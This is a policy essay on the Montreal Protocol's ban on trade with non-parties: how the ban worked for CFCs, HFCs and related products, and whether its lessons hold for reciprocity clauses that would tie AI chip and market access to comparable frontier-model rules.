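# The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties as a model for AI reciprocity clauses

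## The ozone treaty and the cost of regulating first

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut, and later to end, their production and consumption of a group of industrial chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. They also agreed to stop trading those chemicals with non-parties, the countries that had not accepted the treaty's obligations. By 2009 every country had joined. That record makes the trade ban a natural model for a similar rule on artificial intelligence (AI), under which a country would share its market or its technology only with countries that accept comparable limits on the most powerful AI systems. How well the model applies to AI depends on what the ban achieved for ozone and on the problem that led governments to want it.

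### What the chemicals did

Most of the damage came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used them to push the contents out of spray cans, carry heat in refrigerators and air conditioners, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean electronic circuit boards. Halons, a related group containing bromine, put out fires. CFCs were cheap to produce, non-toxic, non-flammable and chemically stable, according to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries.

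CFCs are dangerous because they are stable. *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?*, from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, describes the steps. CFCs barely react with anything in the lower atmosphere and rain does not wash them out, so they build up there until air currents carry them into the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 kilometres up. Ultraviolet light there breaks the molecules apart and frees reactive chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in a catalytic cycle that does not use it up, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before the air sinks and rain removes the chlorine. Bromine from halons works the same way. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer leads to more skin cancer and cataracts, and poorer crops.

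This chemistry shaped the politics in two ways. A tonne of CFC does the same damage wherever it is released, so no country can protect the ozone above its own territory by cutting only its own emissions. The damage also continues long after emissions stop, because some of these gases survive for about a century. A region of severely thinned ozone, the "ozone hole", still opens over Antarctica each spring. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, after an unusually strong polar vortex created ideal conditions for ozone loss.

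### From hypothesis to treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed the mechanism in 1974. Aerosol sprays then accounted for more than half of American use of CFC-11 and CFC-12, two of the most common types. Sprays release the gas at once, so they were the obvious first target. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's chronology, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), three federal agencies banned CFC propellants in spray cans in March 1978, though CFCs were still allowed in sprays as solvents or active ingredients. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, but most of the world did not.

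International talks on controls began in 1981 and went slowly. The United States wanted other countries to restrict particular uses, starting with aerosols. This would have required relatively little change from American industry, which had already given up most of its CFC sprays. The European Community preferred a limit on production capacity. Governments had not resolved this disagreement when they agreed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. The convention committed them to cooperate on research and set out a procedure for adding protocols, but it did not limit any chemical.

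Two months later the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole, and both public opinion and industry's position shifted. According to the OECD, DuPont, the major American producer, said in October 1986 that substitutes for the most important CFCs could be selling in large quantities within five years if the incentives were right. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) attributes industry's shift to companies' recognition that controls were coming anyway, which made research into alternatives the better commercial choice.

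Negotiators adopted the Protocol on 16 September 1987. Developed countries had to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998 and freeze three halons. Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years. The treaty defines consumption as a country's production plus its imports minus its exports. It took effect on 1 January 1989, after enough of the large consuming countries had ratified it.

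The 1987 terms would have been too weak on their own. Dutch and American researchers, whose work the OECD summarises, estimated that skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 with no restrictions and would still double under the original Protocol. Under the version agreed at Copenhagen in 1992, the increase would peak at about 10 per cent around 2060. Parties tightened the treaty repeatedly, with amendments at London in 1990, Copenhagen in 1992, Montreal in 1997 and Beijing in 1999. Each amendment added chemicals or obligations, and between amendments parties brought existing deadlines forward. Permitted production of CFCs and halons ended worldwide in January 2010, apart from very small exemptions. According to NOAA, global consumption of ozone-depleting substances (ODS) fell by 98 per cent between 1986 and 2008. A fifth amendment, agreed at Kigali in 2016, extends the controls to hydrofluorocarbons,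 replacement chemicals that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. It took effect in 2019, according to the World Trade Organization's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*.

### Why nobody wanted to go first

In 1987 American industry used a third of the world's CFC production. American companies sold only a little over $500 million of the chemicals a year, but the goods and services that involved them were worth $28 billion a year, and over $128 billion of installed equipment relied on them. Restricting CFCs therefore meant restricting refrigerators, car air conditioning and computer manufacture, and the industries concerned uniformly said that no acceptable and economically viable alternatives existed.

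If the United States had acted alone, its firms would have paid for new processes while their foreign competitors went on using a cheap and familiar chemical. In *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a report for the US Department of Energy, McDonald (1989) wrote that billions of dollars of exports and hundreds of thousands of jobs were at stake in the transition, and warned that American firms could lose market share if they had to adopt costlier technologies than their rivals. Some production might then have moved abroad, or grown abroad to fill the gap. This effect, in which a restriction causes the restricted activity to grow in states without it, is called leakage. A tonne of the chemical does the same damage to the ozone layer wherever it is emitted, so leakage would have undone some of the benefit of the American restriction.

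Even without leakage, the United States acting alone would have reduced world use only modestly. If a country accounts for a share *s* of world use and cuts its own use by a fraction *c*, and a fraction *L* of that cut reappears elsewhere, world use falls by *s* × *c* × (1 − *L*). The United States accounted for one third of world use, so making the 1987 treaty's 50 per cent cut alone would have reduced the total by about 17 per cent at best. If half of the cut had leaked (an assumption for illustration, not an estimate), the reduction would have been about 8 per cent. American firms would have borne the whole cost in either case.

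The 1978 aerosol ban is the nearest thing to a test of what happens to a first mover, a state that restricts an activity before its competitors do, though its results are mixed. Output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by the companies that reported to the American chemical manufacturers' association fell from 812,522 tonnes in 1974 to under 600,000 in 1982, so the move away from sprays did reduce production. By 1987 output was back at 806,476 tonnes, a rebound McDonald attributed mainly to growing use in other countries and in other applications. Between 1986 and 1987 production rose by under 2 per cent in both the United States and the European Community, and by 36 per cent in the rest of the reporting group.

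The figures show growth abroad after the ban, which looks like leakage, but they do not establish that the ban caused it or that any American plant moved. Much of the increase was in foam rather than aerosols. *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002), a table from the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), shows that sales for aerosols fell by more than half, from 195,000 tonnes in 1976 to about 92,000 in 1982, while sales for rigid, closed-cell foam rose from about 52,000 tonnes in 1976 to 130,000 in 1986. By then total sales of CFC-11 were above their 1976 level. Foam makers would probably have wanted the gas even without the aerosol ban. The episode shows, however, that acting first gave the ozone layer only a few years of relief.

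The American aerosol ban also cost consumers little. The hydrocarbon propellants that replaced CFCs in sprays were cheaper, and one estimate in the OECD report puts consumers' savings at $165 million a year. But the ban later left American firms at a disadvantage under the Protocol, which measured cuts from 1986 and so gave no credit for those made in 1978. Aerosols still accounted for 52.6 per cent of the European Community's consumption of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986, so Europe could in principle have met the whole 50 per cent cut in those two chemicals by giving up CFC sprays, for which cheap alternatives already existed. American firms had to start with refrigeration, air conditioning and foam, where alternatives were harder to find. McDonald thought this mainly gave Europe more time, since everyone expected the limits to tighten until Europe faced the hard cases too. Still, a government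 that watched this happen would have had a reason to delay its own easy cuts until they could count under a treaty.

The most pessimistic cost forecasts proved wrong. A series of American case studies found that many industries eliminated CFCs faster or more cheaply than they had predicted, or with greater environmental benefit. That counts against the first-mover objection as industry put it in 1987, though governments at the time had only the forecasts to go on. McDonald also thought a company could lose its market by switching too late as well as too early.

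### The same objection to AI rules

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer or working software. Developers find the right numbers by training, which means running the model over huge quantities of text and other data and adjusting the numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Training and running such a model require compute, or processing capacity, which comes mostly from AI chips. These specialised processors do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel, and companies install them by the thousand in data centres.

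Governments can limit frontier models by requiring safety tests or a licence before release, making a developer delay, or capping the compute used in a single training run. Opponents reply that a country that restrains its own developers gives a rival the lead. This partly repeats the argument over CFCs. Restrained developers spend time and money that their competitors do not, and some of the work may move abroad, since researchers can emigrate, companies can train models in foreign data centres, and customers can buy online from whichever developer has the better product. The restraining country would also remain exposed to any foreign model that helps criminals break into computer networks or that its own operators cannot control.

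The AI version of this argument goes further than the CFC version. With CFCs, full leakage could at most cancel the first mover's cuts, because a tonne not emitted in Ohio was emitted somewhere else and the ozone layer was no worse off than before (*L* in the formula above was at most about 1). Critics of unilateral AI rules claim that the result can be worse than having no rule, because the rival that takes the lead may be less careful than the developer it overtakes, or may turn the lead into military and economic power over the country that held back. On that view, the harm comes from losing the lead, which can happen even if the world's total amount of risky AI work stays the same.

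The strength of this argument depends on three things that the slogan leaves out and that the analogy with refrigerants cannot settle. The first is the size of the lead compared with the delay. A developer a year ahead of its nearest rival would keep its lead through a three-week test, but one a month ahead would lose it during a year-long pause. The second is the source of the rival's progress. A rival that relies on the first mover's chips, published research or models to imitate will slow down somewhat when the first mover does, while one with its own supply of all three will not. The third is the attitude of the rival's government, which may have its own reasons to fear what its developers are building. In that case, restraint by one side could make restraint by the other easier to justify at home.

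The collective action problem does carry over to AI. Suppose each government would rather have everyone regulate than no one, but would rather not regulate than be the only one to do so. Each then waits for the others, and all can give the same respectable reason for waiting. Arguing that the danger is real does not solve this, because a government can be fully convinced and still not want to act alone.

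### What a reciprocity clause is for

A reciprocity clause is meant to change that calculation by making trade or access depend on the other state having comparable rules. A country might, for example, let foreign companies buy its AI chips or sell AI services to its citizens only if their home governments held frontier developers to similar standards.

A reciprocity clause has two purposes. The first is to bring in non-parties by making it cost more to stay out than to accept the rules. The second is to protect the parties that regulated first while others stay out, so that an unrestrained foreign industry cannot take over their markets or attract their production. The OECD identified the same two purposes behind the ozone trade ban: to encourage universal participation and, where that fell short, to discourage the industry from relocating to non-parties and expanding there.

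A trade restriction can protect firms in the countries that regulate first without reducing the harm those countries want to prevent. If a large importing country shut out foreign goods made under looser rules, the foreign producers might simply sell to everyone else. The threat of a restriction can also be enough to bring a holdout in, and the holdout's new obligations then protect the first movers without the restriction ever being applied. The negotiators of 1987 tried both to protect the first movers and to bring holdouts in with a single article of the treaty, which cut non-parties off from trade in the controlled chemicals and left room to extend the ban to goods that contained the chemicals or were made using them.

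## What the treaty said about trade with countries outside it

The trade rules are in Article 4 of the Protocol. The 1987 version, reproduced in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), had eight short paragraphs. The current version, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, has 26 because the parties added new trade rules, most with their own dates, as they brought more chemicals under control.

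Article 4 restricted trade with non-parties, most strictly for the chemicals themselves. Parties had to ban all trade in them. They also had to ban imports of listed products containing the chemicals, unless they objected to the list. For products made with the chemicals, they only had to decide whether a ban was feasible, and for the technology used to produce the chemicals, they only had to discourage exports.

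### The chemicals themselves

Each party had to stop importing controlled substances from non-parties by 1 January 1990, a year after the Protocol entered into force. At that time the controlled substances were the five CFCs and three halons listed in Annex A. The definition covered a chemical on its own, in a mixture, or in a container used to carry or store it, such as a cylinder of CFC-12. It excluded a chemical inside any other manufactured product, such as the CFC-12 in a refrigerator.

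The import ban took customers away from producers outside the treaty. It did not affect a non-party that made no CFCs and bought them from abroad, since only an export ban could cut off its supply. In the 1987 text, only developing parties had to ban exports to non-parties, starting on 1 January 1993, so developed parties could legally keep selling to them.

This division probably follows from the different limits the treaty placed on the two groups. From 1993, a developed party that sold CFCs to a non-party had to count them against its own consumption limit. A developing party using the ten-year delay faced no cuts yet and could consume up to 0.3 kilograms per person each year, so many developing parties could have counted such sales as consumption and stayed within their limits. Without an export ban, they could have become a supply route to countries that stayed out.

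According to the OECD, the London and Copenhagen amendments extended the ban on exports to non-parties from developing parties to all parties. For the original CFCs and halons, the extended ban began on 1 January 1993, the date already set for developing parties. After that, a country outside the treaty could no longer buy these chemicals from parties or sell to them.

### How the treaty counted exports

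Each party had one limit on production and another on consumption. Negotiators had argued over which of the two to regulate, and the OECD reports that they chose both so that no region would gain a disproportionate commercial advantage. A party multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which measures how much damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11, and then adds up the results for each group of chemicals. CFC-11 and CFC-12 have a value of 1.0 and CFC-113 has 0.8. Because the chemicals in a group were counted together, a party could give up the most easily replaced CFCs first and keep the others for longer.

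From 1 January 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption. It could still subtract exports to another party, because the buyer added the same tonnes to its own consumption as imports. The negotiators made this change because nobody counted the tonnes sold to non-parties, so a developed party could have met its consumption limit while its factories supplied countries that had no limit.

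The effect is easier to see with numbers, which are invented here for illustration. Suppose a developed country had production of 125 units in 1986 and consumption of 100. The 1987 schedule required a 20 per cent cut from July 1993, so the country may produce 100 and consume 80. It makes 100 units, imports 10 and exports 30, of which 20 go to non-parties. If it can subtract all its exports, its consumption is:

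100 + 10 − 30 = 80

That is exactly its limit. If it can subtract only the 10 units that went to parties, its consumption is:

100 + 10 − 10 = 100

The country is now 20 units over its limit, although its production and sales have not changed. It can cut production to 80 and keep selling to the non-parties, which leaves its own users with 60 units (80 + 10 − 30). Or it can cut production to 80 and stop those sales, so its users keep their 80 units but its producers make 20 fewer than the treaty allows. If the non-party customers join the Protocol, however, the country can subtract all 30 exported units again, and neither its users nor its producers lose anything. According to the OECD, the rule was meant to encourage exporting countries to persuade their customers to join.

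The parties replaced the 20 per cent cut with a faster schedule before it was due, and the wider export ban began on the same day as the counting rule. The counting rule still mattered for developed countries that had accepted only the 1987 text, because an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. Those countries could still export CFCs to non-parties, but they had to count those exports as their own consumption. The London Amendment came into force on 10 August 1992, and 65 parties had ratified it by 31 July 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

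The counting rule is still in Article 3, according to the National University of Singapore's consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, but it has little effect now because of the export ban.

### Products that contained the chemicals

A non-party barred from selling CFCs could still have put them into refrigerators and sold the refrigerators. Article 4 therefore gave the parties three years from the Protocol's entry into force to draw up a list of products containing the original CFCs and halons. They adopted the list, Annex D, in Nairobi in June 1991. It has six categories:

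- air conditioning units for cars and trucks;
- domestic and commercial refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pump equipment;
- aerosol products, except medical ones;
- portable fire extinguishers;
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers;
- pre-polymers, which are part-made plastics that manufacturers turn into foam.

The ban covered refrigeration equipment only if its refrigerant or insulation contained the chemicals. It also exempted household effects and similar goods that customs officers normally ignore, so a family could move abroad with its old refrigerator.

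Countries could not attach reservations to the Protocol, so any country that joined had to accept the import ban on the chemicals. However, a party could avoid the obligation for the product list by objecting to it. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), the UN Secretary-General circulated the list on 27 November 1991, and it took effect in full on 27 May 1992 for every party except Singapore. Singapore's government was still studying whether it could control all the products, and in the meantime it accepted the list only for aerosols and for refrigeration and air conditioning equipment other than domestic refrigerators and freezers.

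The list took effect in May 1992, and the other parties then had a year, until 27 May 1993, to ban the listed imports. The OECD's summary table dates the import ban to May 1992, but its main text describes the further year.

Customs officers had to apply the ban, and they sort goods by numerical codes. In UNEP's *Decision III/15*, the parties asked the secretariat to obtain the codes for the listed products from the international customs body. A code identifies the type of product but not the gas inside it, so the American list of codes, which the legal information site FindLaw (2025) reproduces, covers products that "may contain" controlled substances. An officer checking a shipment of refrigerators would still have needed a label, document or test to know whether the ban applied.

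The treaty required parties to ban imports of the listed products from non-parties, but not exports to them. A country outside the treaty could therefore still buy a CFC refrigerator from a party, though after 1993 a party that had accepted the export ban could not sell it the CFC to refill the refrigerator. In 1997 African parties argued that imports of used refrigerators were keeping them dependent on outdated technology. The parties as a whole responded only by recommending that governments regulate trade in old equipment.

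The other gap concerned chemicals added later. The amended Article 4 also called for lists of products containing the chemicals added at London and products containing hydrobromofluorocarbons (HBFCs), one of the groups added at Copenhagen, but the parties never drew up either list. According to the OECD, they judged that a product ban was not worth the effort because the chemicals were due to be phased out before it could take effect and the main producing countries had joined by then.

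### Products made with the chemicals

Manufacturers also used CFCs to make products that did not contain them. Electronics companies used them as solvents to clean circuit boards, and food companies used them to flash-freeze food. If only parties had to give up these uses, factories in non-parties could have kept the cheaper process and exported the products. Governments were reluctant to regulate first because they feared this kind of competition, which could affect many more industries than trade in the chemicals did.

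The 1987 Protocol left open whether to ban imports from non-parties of products made with the chemicals but not containing them. It gave the parties five years from its entry into force, until 1 January 1994, to decide whether banning or restricting these imports was feasible. If it was, the parties would list the products by the same procedure as for products containing the chemicals, with the same right to object.

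The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which advises the parties, examined the question in 1993, and the OECD summarises its findings. A laboratory could detect traces of the chemical in some products, but only at great expense. In others, including electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, it could find nothing because the solvent evaporates. The range of goods that manufacturers might have made with CFCs was also still huge. The panel concluded that the cost of detecting such small amounts greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer, and it advised against a ban.

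At their meeting in Bangkok that year, the parties agreed that a ban was not feasible "at this stage" and asked the panel to review the matter regularly (UNEP, *Decision V/17*). The provision remained in the treaty, but the OECD thought in 1997 that the parties were unlikely ever to use it.

The panel's reasoning was mainly about testing goods at the border. In principle, the parties could have asked exporters to prove how their factories made each product, but for thousands of kinds of goods they would have had to rely on records and inspections in countries with no treaty obligation to provide them. This might have worked for a few important products from a few large factories, but it would have been a much bigger task than stopping cylinders of gas. A ban on products made with AI would face the same difficulty, since a foreign model can help design a product without becoming part of it.

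### Technology, credit and subsidies

A non-party that could not buy CFCs from parties might have built its own factory with knowledge and equipment from companies in those countries. Article 4 was less strict about this technology than about the chemicals, and required each party only to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for producing or using controlled substances. The amended text requires each party to do so "to the fullest practicable extent", which requires more effort but also lets a government argue that stopping a particular sale was not practicable.

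The rule on public money was firmer. Parties could not provide new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help non-parties produce the chemicals, but existing support could continue. The rule covered only production, so a government could still insure exports of equipment that used CFCs, although it was supposed to discourage them. If a company sold a CFC plant to a non-party without public support, its government did not breach the rule, but it still had a duty to discourage the sale.

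Neither rule applied to equipment or technology that helped contain, recycle or destroy the chemicals, or that promoted alternatives. A non-party could therefore still obtain equipment and technology to stop using CFCs, with government support, while parties restricted what it needed to make more.

### Complying outsiders and partial parties

Under paragraph 8, the parties could permit trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties found that it was fully complying with the control measures and had submitted data to show this. A government that had cut its CFC use but had not finished ratifying the treaty could keep trading under this exemption. The ban therefore depended on a country's conduct as well as its membership, which matters for whether trade law allows such a ban.

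To qualify for the exemption, a non-party also had to comply with Article 4 itself, which meant refusing CFCs from other non-parties as the parties did. Otherwise it could have bought CFCs from producers outside the treaty and resold them to the parties. In 1987 the exemption covered only imports from the complying country. The parties extended it to exports once they all had to ban exports to non-parties, because a complying country would otherwise have lost its supplies.

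The parties also had to decide how to treat countries that joined the Protocol but not its amendments. A country that had accepted the 1987 treaty did not have to control the chemicals added in 1990 or 1992 until it ratified the relevant amendment. Without a further rule, it could have declined to ratify and kept trading freely in the new chemicals, because it was already a party to the Protocol.

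Paragraph 9 of the amended article extends the term "State not party to this Protocol", for each substance, to any state that has not agreed to the control measures for that substance. A country can therefore be a party for CFC-11 and a non-party for carbon tetrachloride.

In 1997, the OECD reported that 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, 116 the London Amendment and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment. Forty-seven parties to the Protocol were therefore non-parties for the chemicals added at London, including carbon tetrachloride, which manufacturers use to make CFCs. Parties to the London Amendment could not trade those chemicals with them unless a meeting of the parties granted an exemption. Another 44 countries had ratified the London Amendment but not the Copenhagen one, so 91 in all were non-parties for HBFCs. The rule's effect depended on how much a country needed the chemical, and being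 a non-party for HBFCs mattered little because they had no known uses.

The main differences between the two versions of the rules are these:

| Subject | 1987 text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of the chemicals | All parties ban them within a year of the Protocol's entry into force | All parties ban them, with separate dates for different groups of chemicals |
| Exports of the chemicals | Only developing parties ban them, from 1993 | All parties ban them, from 1993 for the original CFCs and halons |
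| Exports to non-parties in the consumption formula | The exporter cannot subtract them from 1993 | Same rule, with little effect because of the export ban |
| Complying non-parties | They may sell to parties if a meeting agrees | They may sell to parties and buy from them if a meeting agrees |
| Countries that reject an amendment | No special rule | They are non-parties for the chemicals it covers |

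### Hydrofluorocarbons

The Kigali Amendment extends both the limits and the trade ban to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Parties will have to ban HFC imports from non-parties and exports to them, and the rules on technology and public finance will cover HFCs too. The amendment does not call for a list of products containing HFCs, or for a study of products made with them. The trade ban will therefore not cover a refrigerator containing HFCs, even one from a country that has rejected the amendment.

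These rules have not started yet. Under the amendment's entry-into-force article, in UNEP's *Annex I*, most of the amendment took effect on 1 January 2019, on condition that at least 20 parties had ratified it. The changes to Article 4 take effect on 1 January 2033 if at least 70 parties have ratified by then, or otherwise 90 days after the seventieth does. That threshold has already been met, since 163 parties had ratified by November 2024, according to *Kigali Amendment*, a page on an industry website about fluorocarbons.

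Every group of countries will have had to begin limiting HFCs by 2033, when the trade ban begins. According to a UNEP briefing, developed countries started in 2019 and most developing countries in 2024, while a smaller group of developing countries starts in 2028. Parties also had to license HFC imports and exports, by 2019 in most cases and by 2021 for developing countries that needed longer. Governments should therefore have years of trade records by 2033.

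The delay is much longer than for the original chemicals, as the dates on which limits first applied to developed parties and the trade bans began show:

| Chemicals | First limits for developed parties | Import ban | Export ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CFCs | July 1989 | January 1990 | January 1993 |
| Chemicals added at London | 1993 | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons, less damaging replacements for CFCs) | 1996 | January 2004 | January 2004 |
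| HFCs | 2019 | January 2033 | January 2033 |

For the original CFCs, the import ban followed the first limits by about six months. The gap was eight years for HCFCs and is 14 years for HFCs. UNEP's *Decision V/20* records the parties' 1993 request that the expert panel assess the feasibility and implications of a ban for HCFCs and methyl bromide, a pesticide. A country that rejected the Protocol in 1987 had a little over two years before the parties stopped buying its CFCs. A country that rejected the Kigali Amendment in 2016 had about 16 years before the parties would have to stop trading HFCs with it. Most countries ratified the amendment anyway, so either a distant ban was enough to persuade them or they had other reasons to join.

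## Whether the trade ban made countries join and kept production from moving

Ten years after governments adopted the Protocol, no country that made or used a significant amount of CFCs was still outside it. Possible reasons include the trade ban, money for developing countries, their later deadlines and the arrival of substitutes, all of which came within a few years of each other. The OECD concluded in 1997 that nobody could separate their effects, and later statistical work has only partly done so. There is better evidence about which kinds of country the ban probably influenced and which it did not.

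### How fast countries joined

DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000) counts 170 parties in September 1999, seven more than the OECD had counted two years earlier. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman's *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (2023) calculates the average time governments took to ratify the Protocol and its amendments. The table shows these averages alongside the party counts.

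| | 1987 Protocol | London Amendment (1990) | Copenhagen Amendment (1992) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties in 1997 | 163 | 116 | 72 |
| Parties in September 1999 | 170 | 136 | 99 |
| Year the last country ratified | 2009 | 2012 | 2012 |
| Average delay, developed countries | 4.67 years | 4.42 years | 5.43 years |
| Average delay, developing countries | 6.93 years | 7.83 years | 7.92 years |

On these figures, the average developed country joined the original treaty in about 1992 and the average developing country in about 1994. The typical country joined somewhat earlier, because a few very late joiners make the averages later, as states that became independent after 1987 probably do too.

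In 1997, 24 countries were still outside the Protocol. About 120 million people lived in them, roughly 2 per cent of the world's population. Most were newly formed states or countries at war, and none made or used much of the chemicals the Protocol controlled. A government in the middle of a war was unlikely to ratify a treaty to protect its supply of refrigerant. Every country with a large CFC industry had joined by then, though the count does not show why.

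The amendments allow a rough check on how strongly the ban affected ratification. A country that did not ratify the London Amendment lost its trade with parties in two industrial solvents in 1993, while one that did not ratify the Copenhagen Amendment at first lost only trade in HBFCs, which were not in use. If the ban sped up ratification, governments should have ratified London noticeably faster. Developed countries did, by about a year, but developing countries took nearly eight years to ratify each amendment. The comparison is crude, because a government could ratify both on the same day, but it suggests that slow ministries and legislatures explain more of the delay in developing countries than the trade rules do.

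### South Korea

South Korea's case best supports the ban. Korean factories made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the country used in 1989 and 52 per cent a year later. According to the OECD, Korea could probably have become self-sufficient, and so managed without foreign suppliers. Early estimates also put the cost of switching to substitutes well above what Korea could expect from the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay developing parties' added costs. On supply and aid alone, Korea had good reason to stay out.

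Korea's exports made staying outside the Montreal Protocol a problem. Its electronics industry sold $13.5 billion of goods abroad in 1989, mainly to the United States and Europe, which belonged to the treaty. Korea joined in 1992.

The threat to those exports was less definite than this summary suggests. Only a ban on goods made with the chemicals could have reached most of Korea's electronics, and the parties were still considering that ban in 1992 and rejected it a year later. If Korea joined to protect its electronics exports, it did so to avoid a measure that the parties never adopted. That is plausible, because a government with $13.5 billion of sales at stake would not want to wait for an expert panel's ruling, and a Korean manufacturer could not plan a factory on the assumption that customs officers would find the ban too difficult to enforce. But it makes the case evidence for the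 effect of an uncertain threat, which is harder to separate from Korea's other reasons for joining.

The OECD lists six of those:

- concern about the ozone layer, which the public by then shared;
- the prospect of financial help;
- technical cooperation on substitutes;
- the ten-year delay for developing countries;
- pressure from foreign suppliers affected by the 1993 counting rule for exports;
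- clear signals from the multinational companies that made and used CFCs that they were going to abandon them.

Money probably did not decide whether Korea joined, since the expected aid was less than the expected cost. Korea soon lost its developing-country status because its use of the chemicals exceeded the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person. When it regained that status in 1994, the parties asked countries in its position not to draw on the Fund, and Korea agreed.

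The signals from multinational companies are much harder to dismiss. If Korea's customers and competitors were moving to CFC-free production, its electronics firms would have had to follow even if no government had threatened to block their goods, and joining the treaty would then have cost Korea little. The OECD's case that the ban led Korea to join rests more on how well Korea's circumstances fit that explanation than on any record of how its government decided.

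### Why the ban alone did not move India and China

Few developing countries besides Mexico joined before the parties met in London in 1990. DeSombre also lists Nigeria and Venezuela as significant users that had joined by then, but Mexico was the only developing country with its own production to sign at the start. The ten-year delay and the announced trade ban had not been enough to persuade the others to join.

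India and China mattered most because they had nearly 40 per cent of the world's people and, according to one forecast from the time, would use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. Both said they would join only if developed countries provided adequate financial help. They could take that position because they were able to make CFCs themselves and had enormous home markets, so losing trade with the parties threatened them much less than it threatened Korea. DeSombre points out that if producers of that size had stayed out, they could have supplied other non-parties, and the ban would have helped to create a rival trading bloc.

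At their London meeting, the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and a further $80 million to cover India and China. China joined soon afterwards and India in 1992, and membership then grew quickly. DeSombre concludes that the Fund made universal participation possible, and the OECD agrees that some countries would not have joined without it.

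The sequence is suggestive, but the period before London was a poor test of the ban because only the ban on importing the chemicals from non-parties had begun. A developing country that bought its CFCs from developed parties and exported none therefore lost nothing by staying out in 1989. The low interest among such countries shows only that a ban some years away did not hurry them into joining.

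The parties also widened the export ban at the same 1990 London meeting that created the Fund, so the growth in membership that followed came after both a new offer of money and a much harsher penalty. Comparing the years before and after the meeting cannot show how much each contributed.

India's and China's stated terms for joining are better evidence, although a government that meant to join anyway would still have had a reason to ask for money first. China was also more exposed to foreign markets than the argument implies. Its refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, while the Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology increased theirs. Parties did not have to ban imports of CFC refrigerators until 1993, so the ban cannot have caused the fall directly. Foreign buyers may have been turning away from CFC products, or retailers may have been preparing for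 the ban. According to the OECD, the experience helped persuade China to bring forward its final deadline for CFCs and halons by five years, to 2005. Market pressure thus did influence China, but the influence was on how fast it gave up the chemicals after joining.

A small country with no CFC industry would lose its supplies from parties in 1993 if it stayed outside the treaty. If it joined, it could keep buying CFCs, subject to a freeze in 1999 and a final phase-out in 2010, so joining was the surest way to keep using them. The ban probably had most of its effect on these countries, though only after the large producers had joined. According to the OECD, the Fund brought in India and China, and the shrinking market outside the treaty then left almost every other country better off as a party.

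A reciprocity clause for AI would face the same range of holdouts. A state that buys its chips abroad and sells its software to the parties is in roughly Korea's position. A state with its own chips, its own developers and a very large home market is closer to India or China in 1990, and there is no evidence from the Montreal Protocol that a trade ban alone would make such a state join.

### What ratification dates can show

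Economists have tried to go beyond case histories by analysing when each country ratified. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, modelled ratification as a game in which each government repeatedly decides whether to join, while the net benefit of membership rises over time. Each new member could make joining more attractive to the remaining countries, leading them to follow, or less attractive, leading them to wait. Wagner used the dates on which countries ratified the Protocol to estimate the direction and size of this effect.

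Each new party to the Montreal Protocol could make the remaining countries either more or less likely to join. Under the trade ban, a new party shrinks the market left to non-parties, which makes joining more attractive. But it also protects the ozone layer a little more, so a government tempted to free-ride has less need to act itself.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows what the method has to work out. Suppose a government's net benefit from joining *t* years after the treaty opens, when *n* other countries are members, is

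−10 + 2*t* + *dn*

and it joins once this reaches zero. The number *d* is the effect of each existing member. If *d* is zero, the government joins after five years. If there are ten members and *d* is 0.5, it joins after two and a half years, and if *d* is −0.5, it waits seven and a half. But a government whose starting point was −5 instead of −10 would also join after two and a half years with *d* at zero. One ratification date cannot distinguish a country that others drew in from one that was keen to begin with.

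A model of ratification dates has to separate the influence of other members from each country's own benefit from joining. It does this by comparing many countries and making assumptions about what drives each one's benefit, so its estimates are only as good as those assumptions. Even proof that members attracted members would not show that the trade ban was the reason, because pressure from suppliers, substitutes that got cheaper as more firms switched, and imitation would all produce the same pattern of dates. Wagner ran counterfactual experiments on his model to explore different mechanisms, and ratification dates can't support much more than that. The ban exempted only non-parties that the parties judged to be complying fully already, and those countries would make a poor comparison group for holdouts.

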